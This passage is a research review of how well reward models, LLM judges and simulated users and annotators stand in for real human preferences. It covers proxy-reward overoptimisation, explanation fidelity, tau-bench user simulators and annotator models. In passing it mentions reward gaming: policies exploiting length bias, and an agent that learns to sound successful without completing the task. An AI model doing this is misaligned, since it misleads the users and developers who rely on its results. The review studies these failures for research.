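Under this theory, a quarter of the apparent advantage is real at 67% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine-tenths at 90%. If the theory held, a developer could judge how much to trust a proxy's scores from its accuracy alone.

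Wen and colleagues found clear exceptions. When one reward model acted as the true reward, optimising against the proxies caused almost no decline in true quality, but with another, quality fell for nearly all the proxies, including some of similar accuracy. The theory assumes that errors are unrelated to anything the policy can control, which isn't true of a bias towards length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make responses longer, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. In that study too, a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy, although a language model made the final judgements.

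The choice of test pairs also matters. For PPO, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs of excellent and average responses, while pairs of average and poor responses worked better for best-of-n. They think this is because PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model has to judge more high-quality responses. A benchmark with deliberately bad answers may therefore test the wrong distinction for PPO if the flaws are too obvious.

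Benchmarks can also weight a reward model's mistakes by how much harm they would do in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that this usually improves predictions of the trained model's performance across several model families, but the correlation can still be weak.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues studied reward models that generate written explanations of their judgments. They compared RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge responses, with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model. The two models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. But when each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on automated tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Both policies received steadily more reward from the models used to train them.

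A reward model's written explanation can show that it chose the right response for the wrong reason. In an example from *R-Align*, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is clinical. A reward model can correctly choose the sympathetic response but explain that the bullet points make it easier to read. The choice still counts as correct in an accuracy score, but a policy trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

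Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward models' explanations agreed with it. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had an explanation that didn't match, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. They calculated a *fidelity score*, the share of all pairs for which both the verdict and the explanation were right. Across seven reward models, this score correlated with the average performance of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

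Much of that difference comes from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but accuracy no longer looks nearly useless. All six are Qwen3 models or versions that Lai and colleagues trained, including two trained specifically to give better explanations. Still, a developer would want to detect a reward model that looks fine on a benchmark but ruins the policy, and fidelity did flag RRM-32B.

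A reward model that explains its verdicts well may not train a good policy. A language model's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict, and Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before answering usually trained worse story-writing policies than judges that did not. The reference explanations in *R-Align* also reflect Gemini's judgments about what matters in a response. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's assessments of the explanations against human annotators, but they did not ask people to compare the trained policies. Testing whether fidelity predicts human preferences would require repeating the PPE experiment with reward models that explain their verdicts.

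## Do results with simulated users hold for real users?

Unlike a reward model, a simulated user has to imitate how people behave as well as how they judge. It has to pursue a goal, explain it, and react when the system gets it wrong. In the studies below, a personalisation method that did well with simulated users also did well with real ones, though by a smaller margin. Customer-service agents mostly succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. Each of the two customer-service studies tested only one agent with real people, so they can't show whether simulated customers would rank competing agents correctly.

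### Personalisation trained on invented people

Training a personalised chatbot requires many choices between answers from each of many people, and such data are hard to collect. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users instead. Its method, few-shot preference optimisation, puts a handful of a user's past choices in the prompt and trains the model to write answers that this user would prefer. After training on many users, the model can adapt to a new one from about eight choices.

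For the largest of three tasks, called role-play, they created 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. They then built the preference data in four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote the questions. Anyone might ask some of them, while others suited a particular trait, such as a question about retirement.
2. Language models listed several viewpoints on each question and wrote an answer from each one. On learning to cook, one answer might recommend YouTube videos and another a cooking class.
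3. If a persona was too vague to settle a choice, a language model chose at random and added a detail to the persona that would lead to the same choice next time.
4. A language model chose between answers on each persona's behalf. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the order changed the verdict.

The third step made the personas much more predictable. When GPT-4o judged the same pair repeatedly for the same persona, the average entropy of its choices fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly equivalent to moving from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. Consistent users give the model a clear pattern to learn, but they are probably easier to personalise for than real people.

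Prompted with the persona's description, GPT-4o then compared each method's answers with those of the base model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The test personas and questions did not appear in training.

| Method | Win rate over base model, invented users | Win rate over base model, real people |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with some of the user's choices in its prompt | 63.2% | – |
| Ordinary preference training (IPO) | 72.4% | – |
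| FSPO | 82.6% | 68.2% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% | – |
| Base model with the full persona in its prompt | 90.9% | – |

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people for the human study, evenly split across genders and continents. Each person first chose between pairs of answers, which gave the model examples of their tastes. They then compared FSPO's personalised answers with a baseline's on 11 new questions. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the base model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the synthetic dataset.

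Only the 68.2% win rate can be compared directly with an automated result, because the automated test compared every method with the base model. FSPO beat the base model 82.6% of the time with simulated users and 68.2% with real ones, so its lead over an even split fell from 32.6 points to 18.2. The paper's headline figures of 87% for simulated users and 70% for real users are less comparable, since they appear to average over different tasks and baselines.

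The study is small, but its result is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each participant's 11 answers carried no more information than one answer, the standard error would be about 6.6 points, and 68.2% would still be clearly above 50%.

The study does not show how much of the improvement came from personalisation. In the automated test, ordinary preference training beat the base model 72.4% of the time, apparently without any information about the individual user. Participants might have liked that model about as much as FSPO, but they never compared the two. Showing them some answers personalised for somebody else would have been a good control. The human study also included just one personalisation method, so while it is evidence that training on invented people can produce answers that real people like, it does not show whether tests with invented people can identify the best method.

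### Replacing simulated customers with people

In customer service, the user's behaviour affects whether the system succeeds. *τ-bench*, a widely used test of AI agents, has a language model play a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policies and update a database. It earns a reward of 1 if the database ends up in the correct state and 0 otherwise.

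In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer across all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, for a total of 495 conversations. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often than with people when the simulators were four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the four models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

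Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator alone can noticeably change an agent's score. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on *τ-bench*'s 115 retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. Average success over three runs was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer simulators may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training, which could account for part of the difference. A developer who updates the simulator between two tests could see a gain of almost nine points and wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

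### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons between simulators and people into one score out of 100, the *User-Sim Index*:

index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + 100 × (1 − rating error)) / 6

D1 to D4 measure behaviour, namely communication style, how the customer gives information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each is an average over several features, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If the simulator's figure for a feature is M and people's is H, the score for that feature is

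200 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7.

*Calibration error* is the average gap between the agent's success with the simulator and its success with people. The researchers sorted tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the gap at each level, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. *Rating error* is the average difference between the simulator's and people's answers to a survey about the conversation, as a fraction of each scale.

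The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7, although newer GPT models tended to score higher than older ones.

The index measures how closely a simulator resembles real users, not how well it predicts an agent's performance with them. The table shows a few of the 31 simulators, with calibration error in percentage points.

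| Customer | Communication style (D1) | Calibration error | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest scores on the index, but it predicted the agent's success as well as another group of people did. GPT-5.1 ranks fourth of the 31 on the index, yet its calibration error is twice as large. UserLM-8B also scores low, even though its developers trained it on 384,000 real conversations, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

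Calibration error is more useful than the overall index to someone who only wants to estimate an agent's success rate. The index also includes a style score, which covers features such as the frequency of dashes that probably have little effect on whether an agent can change a flight.

### Why are simulated customers easier to serve?

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators create an "easy mode" by being too cooperative. Simulated customers tend to volunteer complete information early, stay polite, and suggest another approach when something goes wrong. In one retail task, a person returning an air purifier identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it wrote full sentences, confirmed the order and refund method, and needed three.

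Real customers' short, incomplete messages plausibly make the agent's job harder. But neither study tested whether the agent's success changes when only the customers' cooperativeness does, so this is still a hypothesis.

Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure. With people, they blamed the customer for 62.2% of failures and the agent for 24.5%. With the simulator, they blamed the customer for 40.0% and the agent for 48.9%. A developer who studies only simulated conversations may therefore spend too much effort on the agent's errors and too little on helping it handle customers who misunderstand or leave something out.

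Some of these human errors may come from the experiment. A participant who skims the instructions can forget a request that a real customer would remember. But real customers often have vaguer goals than a written task and more reason to get angry. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to filter out human conversations in which the participant didn't play the role well enough, which probably removed some of the most difficult ones. Agents could therefore do better or worse with real customers than with these participants.

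Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Overall, the simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

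### Do simulators underestimate or overestimate success?

While Zhou and colleagues mostly found that simulators overestimate success, Seshadri and colleagues report errors in both directions. Their human study used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, with GPT-4o again as the agent. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 0% of the time with simulated users but 30.8% of the time with US participants. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users but only 39.0% of the time with people.

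Much of the apparent underestimate probably comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer and sorted tasks by the number of successes. If the agent failed a task all five times, it could not do worse with real people, so any success with a person counted as an underestimate by the simulator. Luck also makes some tasks look harder than they are. If the agent completes a task 30% of the time, it has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. For the same reasons, the simulator can only overestimate the agent's success on tasks it completed all five times.

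These difficulty levels were unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use fewer polite phrases and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. Zhou and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by averaging each task's success over all the simulators, so a task's apparent difficulty depended less on chance results from any one simulator.

The overestimate on moderate tasks is more convincing, because the real rate could have been higher or lower than the simulated 60%, but it is based on only three tasks.

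Averaged over all 18 tasks, the two studies agree that simulated customers are easier for the agent than real ones. The agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with US participants. The 50.0% results from choosing equal numbers of tasks at simulated success rates from 0% to 100%, but later runs on the same tasks support the conclusion. Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator typical names and a city from India, Kenya or Nigeria. The agent succeeded 55.6% of the time with simulated Indian customers and 46.2% with real ones, compared with 51.1% and 43.5% for Kenya, and 47.8% and 43.7% for Nigeria. These differences are modest, and the simulated rates varied by about four to seven points between runs.

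### Differences between groups of people

The same simulator can represent some groups better than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age with dialect or country. The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), by their own description. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

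| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences in success rates between countries were small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two US groups was larger and statistically significant. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the older AAVE group included only 22 people. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right kind of action but got the details wrong.

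Calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE. Both groups were compared with the same simulated results, which had an average success rate of 50%. The AAVE group's success rate was 39.4%, and this difference of about 10.6 points accounts for roughly half of its calibration error. The higher error for AAVE therefore does not necessarily mean that the simulator's conversations resembled that group's less closely.

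The study also can't isolate the effect of dialect, because the two US groups differed in race as well. The analysis adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but other differences could remain. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that uses one simulated customer reports a single success rate, which would hide an 11-point difference between groups of real users.

A single change to the simulator may not help everyone. When researchers made it less polite, calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. They also sorted the tasks into new difficulty levels, which may explain some of the change.

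### Inflated ratings and missing rewards

Simulated users often rate conversations as well as take part in them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants answered eight rating questions after each task, covering whether the task succeeded, how efficient and human-like the agent was, and whether they would use it again. Language models answered the same questions about the same conversations.

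The researchers looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as those of a typical simulator. It rated the agent higher than people did, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale for being human-like and by 0.83 points on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. Yet it was slightly less likely than people to rate the task as completed, so it was not more generous on every question.

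Inflated ratings from simulated users overstate how satisfied real people will be. Like other biases, they would distort a comparison between two agents only if the inflation were greater for one of them, perhaps because of its polished, friendly manner. Testing this would require human ratings of at least two agents.

*τ-bench*'s reward had little connection with people's ratings. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, compared with 67% of those with a reward of 1. They judged the other 33% to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also nearly the same for both rewards.

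Some of this disagreement arises because an agent that correctly refuses a request under company policy can earn the full reward, even though the customer doesn't get what they wanted. The reward was 1 in 81% of the conversations that participants said had ended this way. Customers can also misjudge success if they don't notice, for example, that the agent changed the wrong order. The benchmark's tasks and rewards also contain known errors.

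A developer therefore needs both the database check and the survey, because they measure different things. Training an agent only on the database check would not directly reward it for being quick or pleasant, and an agent could learn to sound successful without making the right change if it were trained only on customers' ratings.

### What language models expect people to like

A simulated user's ratings depend on the underlying model's predictions of what people like. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared such predictions with votes on Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions. Because the number of votes depends heavily on how many people see a question, they ranked each answer only against others to the same question, and sorted the answers into four levels of popularity.

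For 900 of the questions, the researchers asked language models from four families to write an answer for each popularity level. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored the real and AI-written answers for *logic* (claims, evidence and reasoning), *affect* (emotion and appeals to values) and *expression* (readability and memorable phrasing). The researchers trained a statistical model to predict an answer's popularity level from these scores.

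A predictor trained on AI-written answers ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.947. On real answers its correlation was −0.073, no better than guessing. Part of this drop occurs because votes are hard to predict from text alone. Even the predictor that the researchers used to validate their scores on real answers reached only 0.359, so it is fairer to compare −0.073 with that than with 0.947.

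The models seem to put more explicit reasoning into answers that are meant to be popular. In DeepSeek's answers, the correlation between logic and the intended level of popularity was 0.54 to 0.68, depending on the type of question. In real answers, the correlation between logic and votes was −0.11 to 0. Expression correlated more positively with real votes, but only at 0.11 to 0.22. When four language models judged the real answers directly, the average correlations between their rankings and the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18.

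Zhang and colleagues also asked 100 university students, all regular users of such sites, to compare AI-written answers with real ones. Every student judged the same 400 pairs. In 134 pairs, the AI answer was a model's unedited output. A majority of students preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of these 134 pairs (95% interval 52.0% to 68.3%), even though a majority thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3%.

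The students' choices and the sites' votes need not conflict. Votes show which human answers did better than others, but they also depend on the author, the timing and how the site orders its pages. The students compared human answers with AI answers and saw none of that information. Still, the results show that "real human preferences" can mean different things. A simulated user that predicts annotators' choices well might predict votes poorly, and a reward model trained on votes, such as the one Raychev and colleagues used for short stories, could predict votes well but annotators' choices poorly.

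Making AI answers statistically more like real ones did not clearly make people like them more. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the AI answers to remove excessive explanation, which reduced the measured differences from real answers by an average of 54.4%. The students preferred the rewritten answers to real ones in 67.4% of pairs, up from 60.4% for the original AI answers, but the intervals for the two figures overlap.

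## How can simulated annotators be made more like people?

Most proposals start with a simple simulated annotator and add a single human trait, such as carelessness or a different standard of judgment. Others fit the simulator directly to records of what people wrote, answered or rated.

### Mistakes, ties and short memories

*B-Pref*, the benchmark for control tasks by Lee and colleagues, uses one formula for all its simulated teachers. The teacher scores each clip by adding up its programmed rewards, counting back from the last step:

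score = r(H) + γ × r(H − 1) + γ² × r(H − 2) + …

Here H is the number of steps in the clip, and r(H) is the reward at the last step. The teacher then chooses between the clips using the Bradley–Terry formula, with these scores as the rewards and β as the rationality coefficient.

The oracle has an infinite β, and its γ is 1, so every step counts equally. Each of the other five teachers differs from the oracle in one way.

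| Teacher | Difference from the oracle | Human trait |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Inconsistent choices, mainly on close pairs |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its choices | Slips, even on obvious pairs |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips' total rewards are below a threshold | Unwillingness to choose between two bad clips |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | Indifference between similar clips |
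| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Remembering the end of a clip best |

For the myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight.

The threshold for skips and ties is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length. If the policy averages 600 points in a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step clip earns about 30 points, so the threshold is 3 points. This threshold makes the Skip teacher less like a person than it sounds. Early in training, when a robot mostly flails, nearly every clip earns about as much as the average, so the teacher rarely skips. People in the study by Metcalf and colleagues often called such pairs ties.

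Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method by Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE has the policy explore before collecting any feedback, and rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never give a wrong label, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. A standard remedy for wrong labels, training the reward model to assign each label a probability of 95% instead of 100%, barely helped.

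On the hardest walking task, with a four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers produced better policies than the oracle. This supports Metcalf and colleagues' suggestion that forcing a choice between two similar clips trains the reward model on differences that don't matter.

The main weakness of these teachers is that their preferences all come from the programmed reward, and they differ only in how accurately their answers reflect it. Lee and colleagues also chose the size of each fault themselves instead of measuring it in people, and tested only one fault at a time.

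*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) applies similar faults to a different kind of feedback. Its method teaches a simulated robot a range of skills, such as running and backflips. The labeller watches one clip at a time and either names the behaviour or calls it irrelevant. The simulated labeller finds the behaviour that fits best and is more likely to name it the higher the reward for that behaviour, so it sometimes calls a poorly executed run irrelevant.

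When 10% of the labels were wrong, the skills got only a little worse. When more than half were wrong, the skills were much worse at first, but further training on the task's own reward still improved them. Giving more weight to the start or the end of a clip also did some harm, and it made little difference which. The clips were only 25 steps long, which may have hidden a difference. (Hussonnois and colleagues call the labeller that favours the end "amnesic" and the one that favours the start "myopic", whereas *B-Pref*'s myopic teacher favours the end.)

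The researchers also tried real labels in a simple task, where a point moves around a circular room. They gave 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes and disagreed with the simulator 30% of the time, yet the robot learned similar skills. One cause of disagreement was that the simulator rejected paths that ended just outside a target region, while people often accepted them. This consistent leniency could matter more in a task where near misses do more harm.

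### Judging a clip by what was possible

*B-Pref*'s teachers all judge a clip by the rewards it contains. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They call this shortfall *regret*. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (total reward during the clip + V(end))

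V is the most reward that anyone could still earn from a given position. A clip of perfect behaviour has a regret of 0. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret 1 − regret 2))

In an invented example, a delivery van pays $1 for each move and earns $50 when it arrives. Two clips of the van both start six moves from the destination, so it can earn at most $50 − $6 = $44. In clip A, the van drives two moves towards the destination. In clip B, it drives two moves away and picks up a $1 coin, which is worth less than the detour costs.

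| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | 44 | 44 |
| Total reward during the clip | −2 | −1 |
| V(end) | 46 | 42 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of being preferred, judging by total reward | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being preferred, judging by regret | 95% | 5% |

Most people would probably choose clip A because the van is going the right way, but a teacher that adds up rewards usually chooses clip B.

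Knox and colleagues tested both models with a similar delivery game. Crowdworkers learned the payoffs in dollars, drove the van themselves, and then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The two models gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 57% and 54%, so neither is very accurate. A more direct test used only pairs whose total rewards differed by the same amount. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, which total reward cannot explain.

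Knox and colleagues then used each model to learn the game's rewards from the human choices. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model more often led to a near-optimal policy. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. The total-reward model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices specifically to help it. Without that batch, it led to a policy worse than moving at random.

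A teacher based on regret is harder to build than an oracle because it requires computing the best possible behaviour from every position. A computer can do this for a 10-by-10 grid, but for a walking robot it would first have to solve the task. The model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. The crowdworkers had learned the exact payoffs, so recognising the best behaviour was easier for them than it would be for someone judging an unfamiliar robot.

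### Reading claim by claim

For long texts, a realistic annotator may also need a way of reading. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, designed an interface that splits two chatbot answers into single claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the answers. Before recruiting people, they simulated four ways of judging an answer's helpfulness:

- scoring the whole text
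- scoring each claim separately and combining the scores
- doing the same, but only for claims relevant to the question
- also giving weight to claims with a close match in the other answer.

A language model gave the scores, and the researchers varied the simulated annotator's rationality coefficient from 0 to 10. On 50 pairs from a public dataset of human preferences, the fourth strategy agreed with the human labels most often at every coefficient. When the coefficient was below 2, all three claim-based strategies beat reading the whole text. Above 3, the benefit of splitting the text levelled off.

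Part of this advantage may come from how the claims' scores are combined. Shi and colleagues describe the combined score as an average, but their formulas add the scores. Suppose one answer deserves a score of 0.8 and the other 0.6. With β = 1, an annotator who scores whole texts picks the better answer 55% of the time. If each answer has ten claims with those same scores, the totals are 8 and 6, and the annotator picks the better answer 88% of the time. The claim-based annotator would then look more accurate at low rationality only because adding scores widens the gap between the answers relative to the noise.

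A study with 160 people supported the main prediction. Participants matched the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% of the time with ordinary text. The gain was 6.4 points among those who weren't always fully certain, which is consistent with the simulation, where less rational annotators benefited more. The interface also added an average of 18 seconds to each judgment, which the simulation did not include.

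The simulated annotators give equal attention to every claim that passes the filter, while real readers pick a few to compare. Splitting a text into claims also discards its tone and coherence, so this kind of annotator would be a poor choice for experiments on style.

### Differences between people

A single simulated annotator can't represent people who disagree with each other. The usual solution is to give the language model *personas*, descriptions of particular people to imitate. Another is to build many varied annotators and choose the mix that best reproduces real people's answers.

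Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, compared the two approaches on 14 US opinion surveys. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes up to 300 profiles, drawing on a bank of attributes such as political ideology and cognitive biases. Another copy of the model answers the survey as each of these people.
2. When the simulated people nearly all agree on a question, the system invents new attributes that might divide them and writes more profiles.
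3. A regression finds a small set of profiles, and a weight for each, whose combined answers match the real percentages on 85% of the questions. The researchers test the result on the other 15%.

Two competing methods used the same regression but different profiles. One asked the model for diverse people, and the other used a set of 1,000 personas based on US census data. The mean squared error was 0.014 for the new method, 0.025 for the diverse people and 0.029 for the census personas, or typical errors of about 12, 16 and 17 percentage points for each answer option. Realistic demographics did not reduce the error, probably because the census personas gave less varied answers than the new method's profiles.

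The regression mattered even more than the profiles. On one survey about science, giving every profile equal weight raised the squared error from 0.0087 to 0.0332, which means the error rose from about 9 to 18 percentage points. AlpacaFarm also relied on a varied pool of 13 annotators, but such a pool can still have the wrong average opinion.

Wang and colleagues also took profiles written for the United States and refitted only their weights to answers from Hong Kong. On average, the reweighted profiles predicted Hong Kong's answers better than profiles written for Hong Kong did. But the local profiles more often did better on questions where the two populations differed most, and a separate simulation is most useful for those questions.

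The weights apply to new questions within the same survey but not to other surveys, so they might not carry over from political opinions to preferences between chatbot answers. Researchers could use the same method for chatbot comparisons, but they would first need human choices on some of them. The method also reproduces percentages without matching any simulated person to a real one, so it would suit research on average preferences better than research on personalisation.

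### User models trained on real conversations

Simulated users need realistic behaviour as well as realistic preferences. Chatbots prompted to play users are poor at imitating human behaviour because their developers trained them to be clear, thorough and cooperative. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to write the human side of the conversation. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted. Their model, UserLM-8B, learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned when to end the conversation, which prompted chatbots often fail to do.

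UserLM-8B predicted real users' messages much better than prompted chatbots did. Its opening messages were about as varied as real ones. In pairs of openings, 94.6% of words were distinct, compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o. Starting from a *base* model, which has learned only to continue text, worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found that a base model worked better than its assistant version, but it tested only one pair of models on one writing task.

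On maths and coding problems, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8B replaced a prompted chatbot as the simulated user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but a simulator can also lower the score by leaving out details a real user would have mentioned. Zhou and colleagues saw low success rates with specially trained simulators, which suggests that such simulators can make a task too hard.

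A newer version, UserLM-2.0, is meant to sound natural while staying on task. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), the best prompted assistant, GPT-5.6-Sol, passed a naturalness test only 10.2% of the time. UserLM-2.0 did much better but still trailed real conversations by 28.2 percentage points. It cost $0.11 to produce 100 usable conversations, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

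The best evidence that realistic simulated users matter comes from training assistants with them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users, all built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. They kept the training algorithm and the judges that supplied the reward the same. Three language models then judged the trained assistants on WildBench, a set of real users' requests.

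| Simulated user in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant on WildBench |
|---|---|
| Prompted to play a user | 55.4% |
| Same, but starting from a real user's first message | 59.9% |
| Same, with a persona such as "impatient" | 61.3% |
| Trained on real conversations | 68.4% |

WildBench's requests come from the same collection of conversations as the last simulator's training data, which may favour that simulator. However, a study with 283 people gave a similar result. They preferred the assistant trained with the realistic simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to one trained with a prompted role-player 57.3% of the time. They preferred the role-player's assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, so training with the role-player brought no detectable benefit.

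The ranking of the three prompted versions is based only on WildBench, where the persona version did slightly better than the version that started from a real message, though the difference could be due to chance. Using a larger model for the persona-based simulator brought no clear gain. But enlarging the simulator trained on real conversations from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%.

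The realistic simulator helped most with creative writing, role-playing and editing, and made no significant difference in maths or coding. This fits the idea that success on open-ended tasks depends more on how well the assistant responds to the user. However, GPT-4o scored lower on maths and code when UserLM-8B simulated the user, so realism can still matter when *testing* an assistant on these tasks.

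### Tuning a judge to human ratings

Researchers can fit a judge to human records in much the same way. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The researchers left the judge's parameters unchanged and trained a *soft prompt*, a series of 32 numerical vectors placed before the written instructions. Training adjusted these vectors until the judge's ratings matched the average human rating, rounded to a whole number.

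Tuning four models for three kinds of rating raised their agreement with people in all 12 cases, as measured by Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three kinds of rating. But the GPT models received only short written instructions and no examples of human ratings, so this doesn't show that the smaller model is a better judge in general.

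Much of the improvement may come from using the scale correctly. With short instructions, Llama 3.1 8B had an α of −0.54 for toxicity, partly because it used the scale in reverse. Reversing its ratings raised α to 0.39, and giving the model the full guidelines written for the human raters raised α to 0.64. Tuning raised it further, but the human guidelines are worth trying first.

Tuning on shopping-chatbot ratings also improved all four judges on ToxiGen, a separate set of toxic and harmless statements, where the best reached an α of 0.62. Agreement was still lower than on the shopping data, so a judge tuned to one set of ratings needs new checks before researchers use it on other data.

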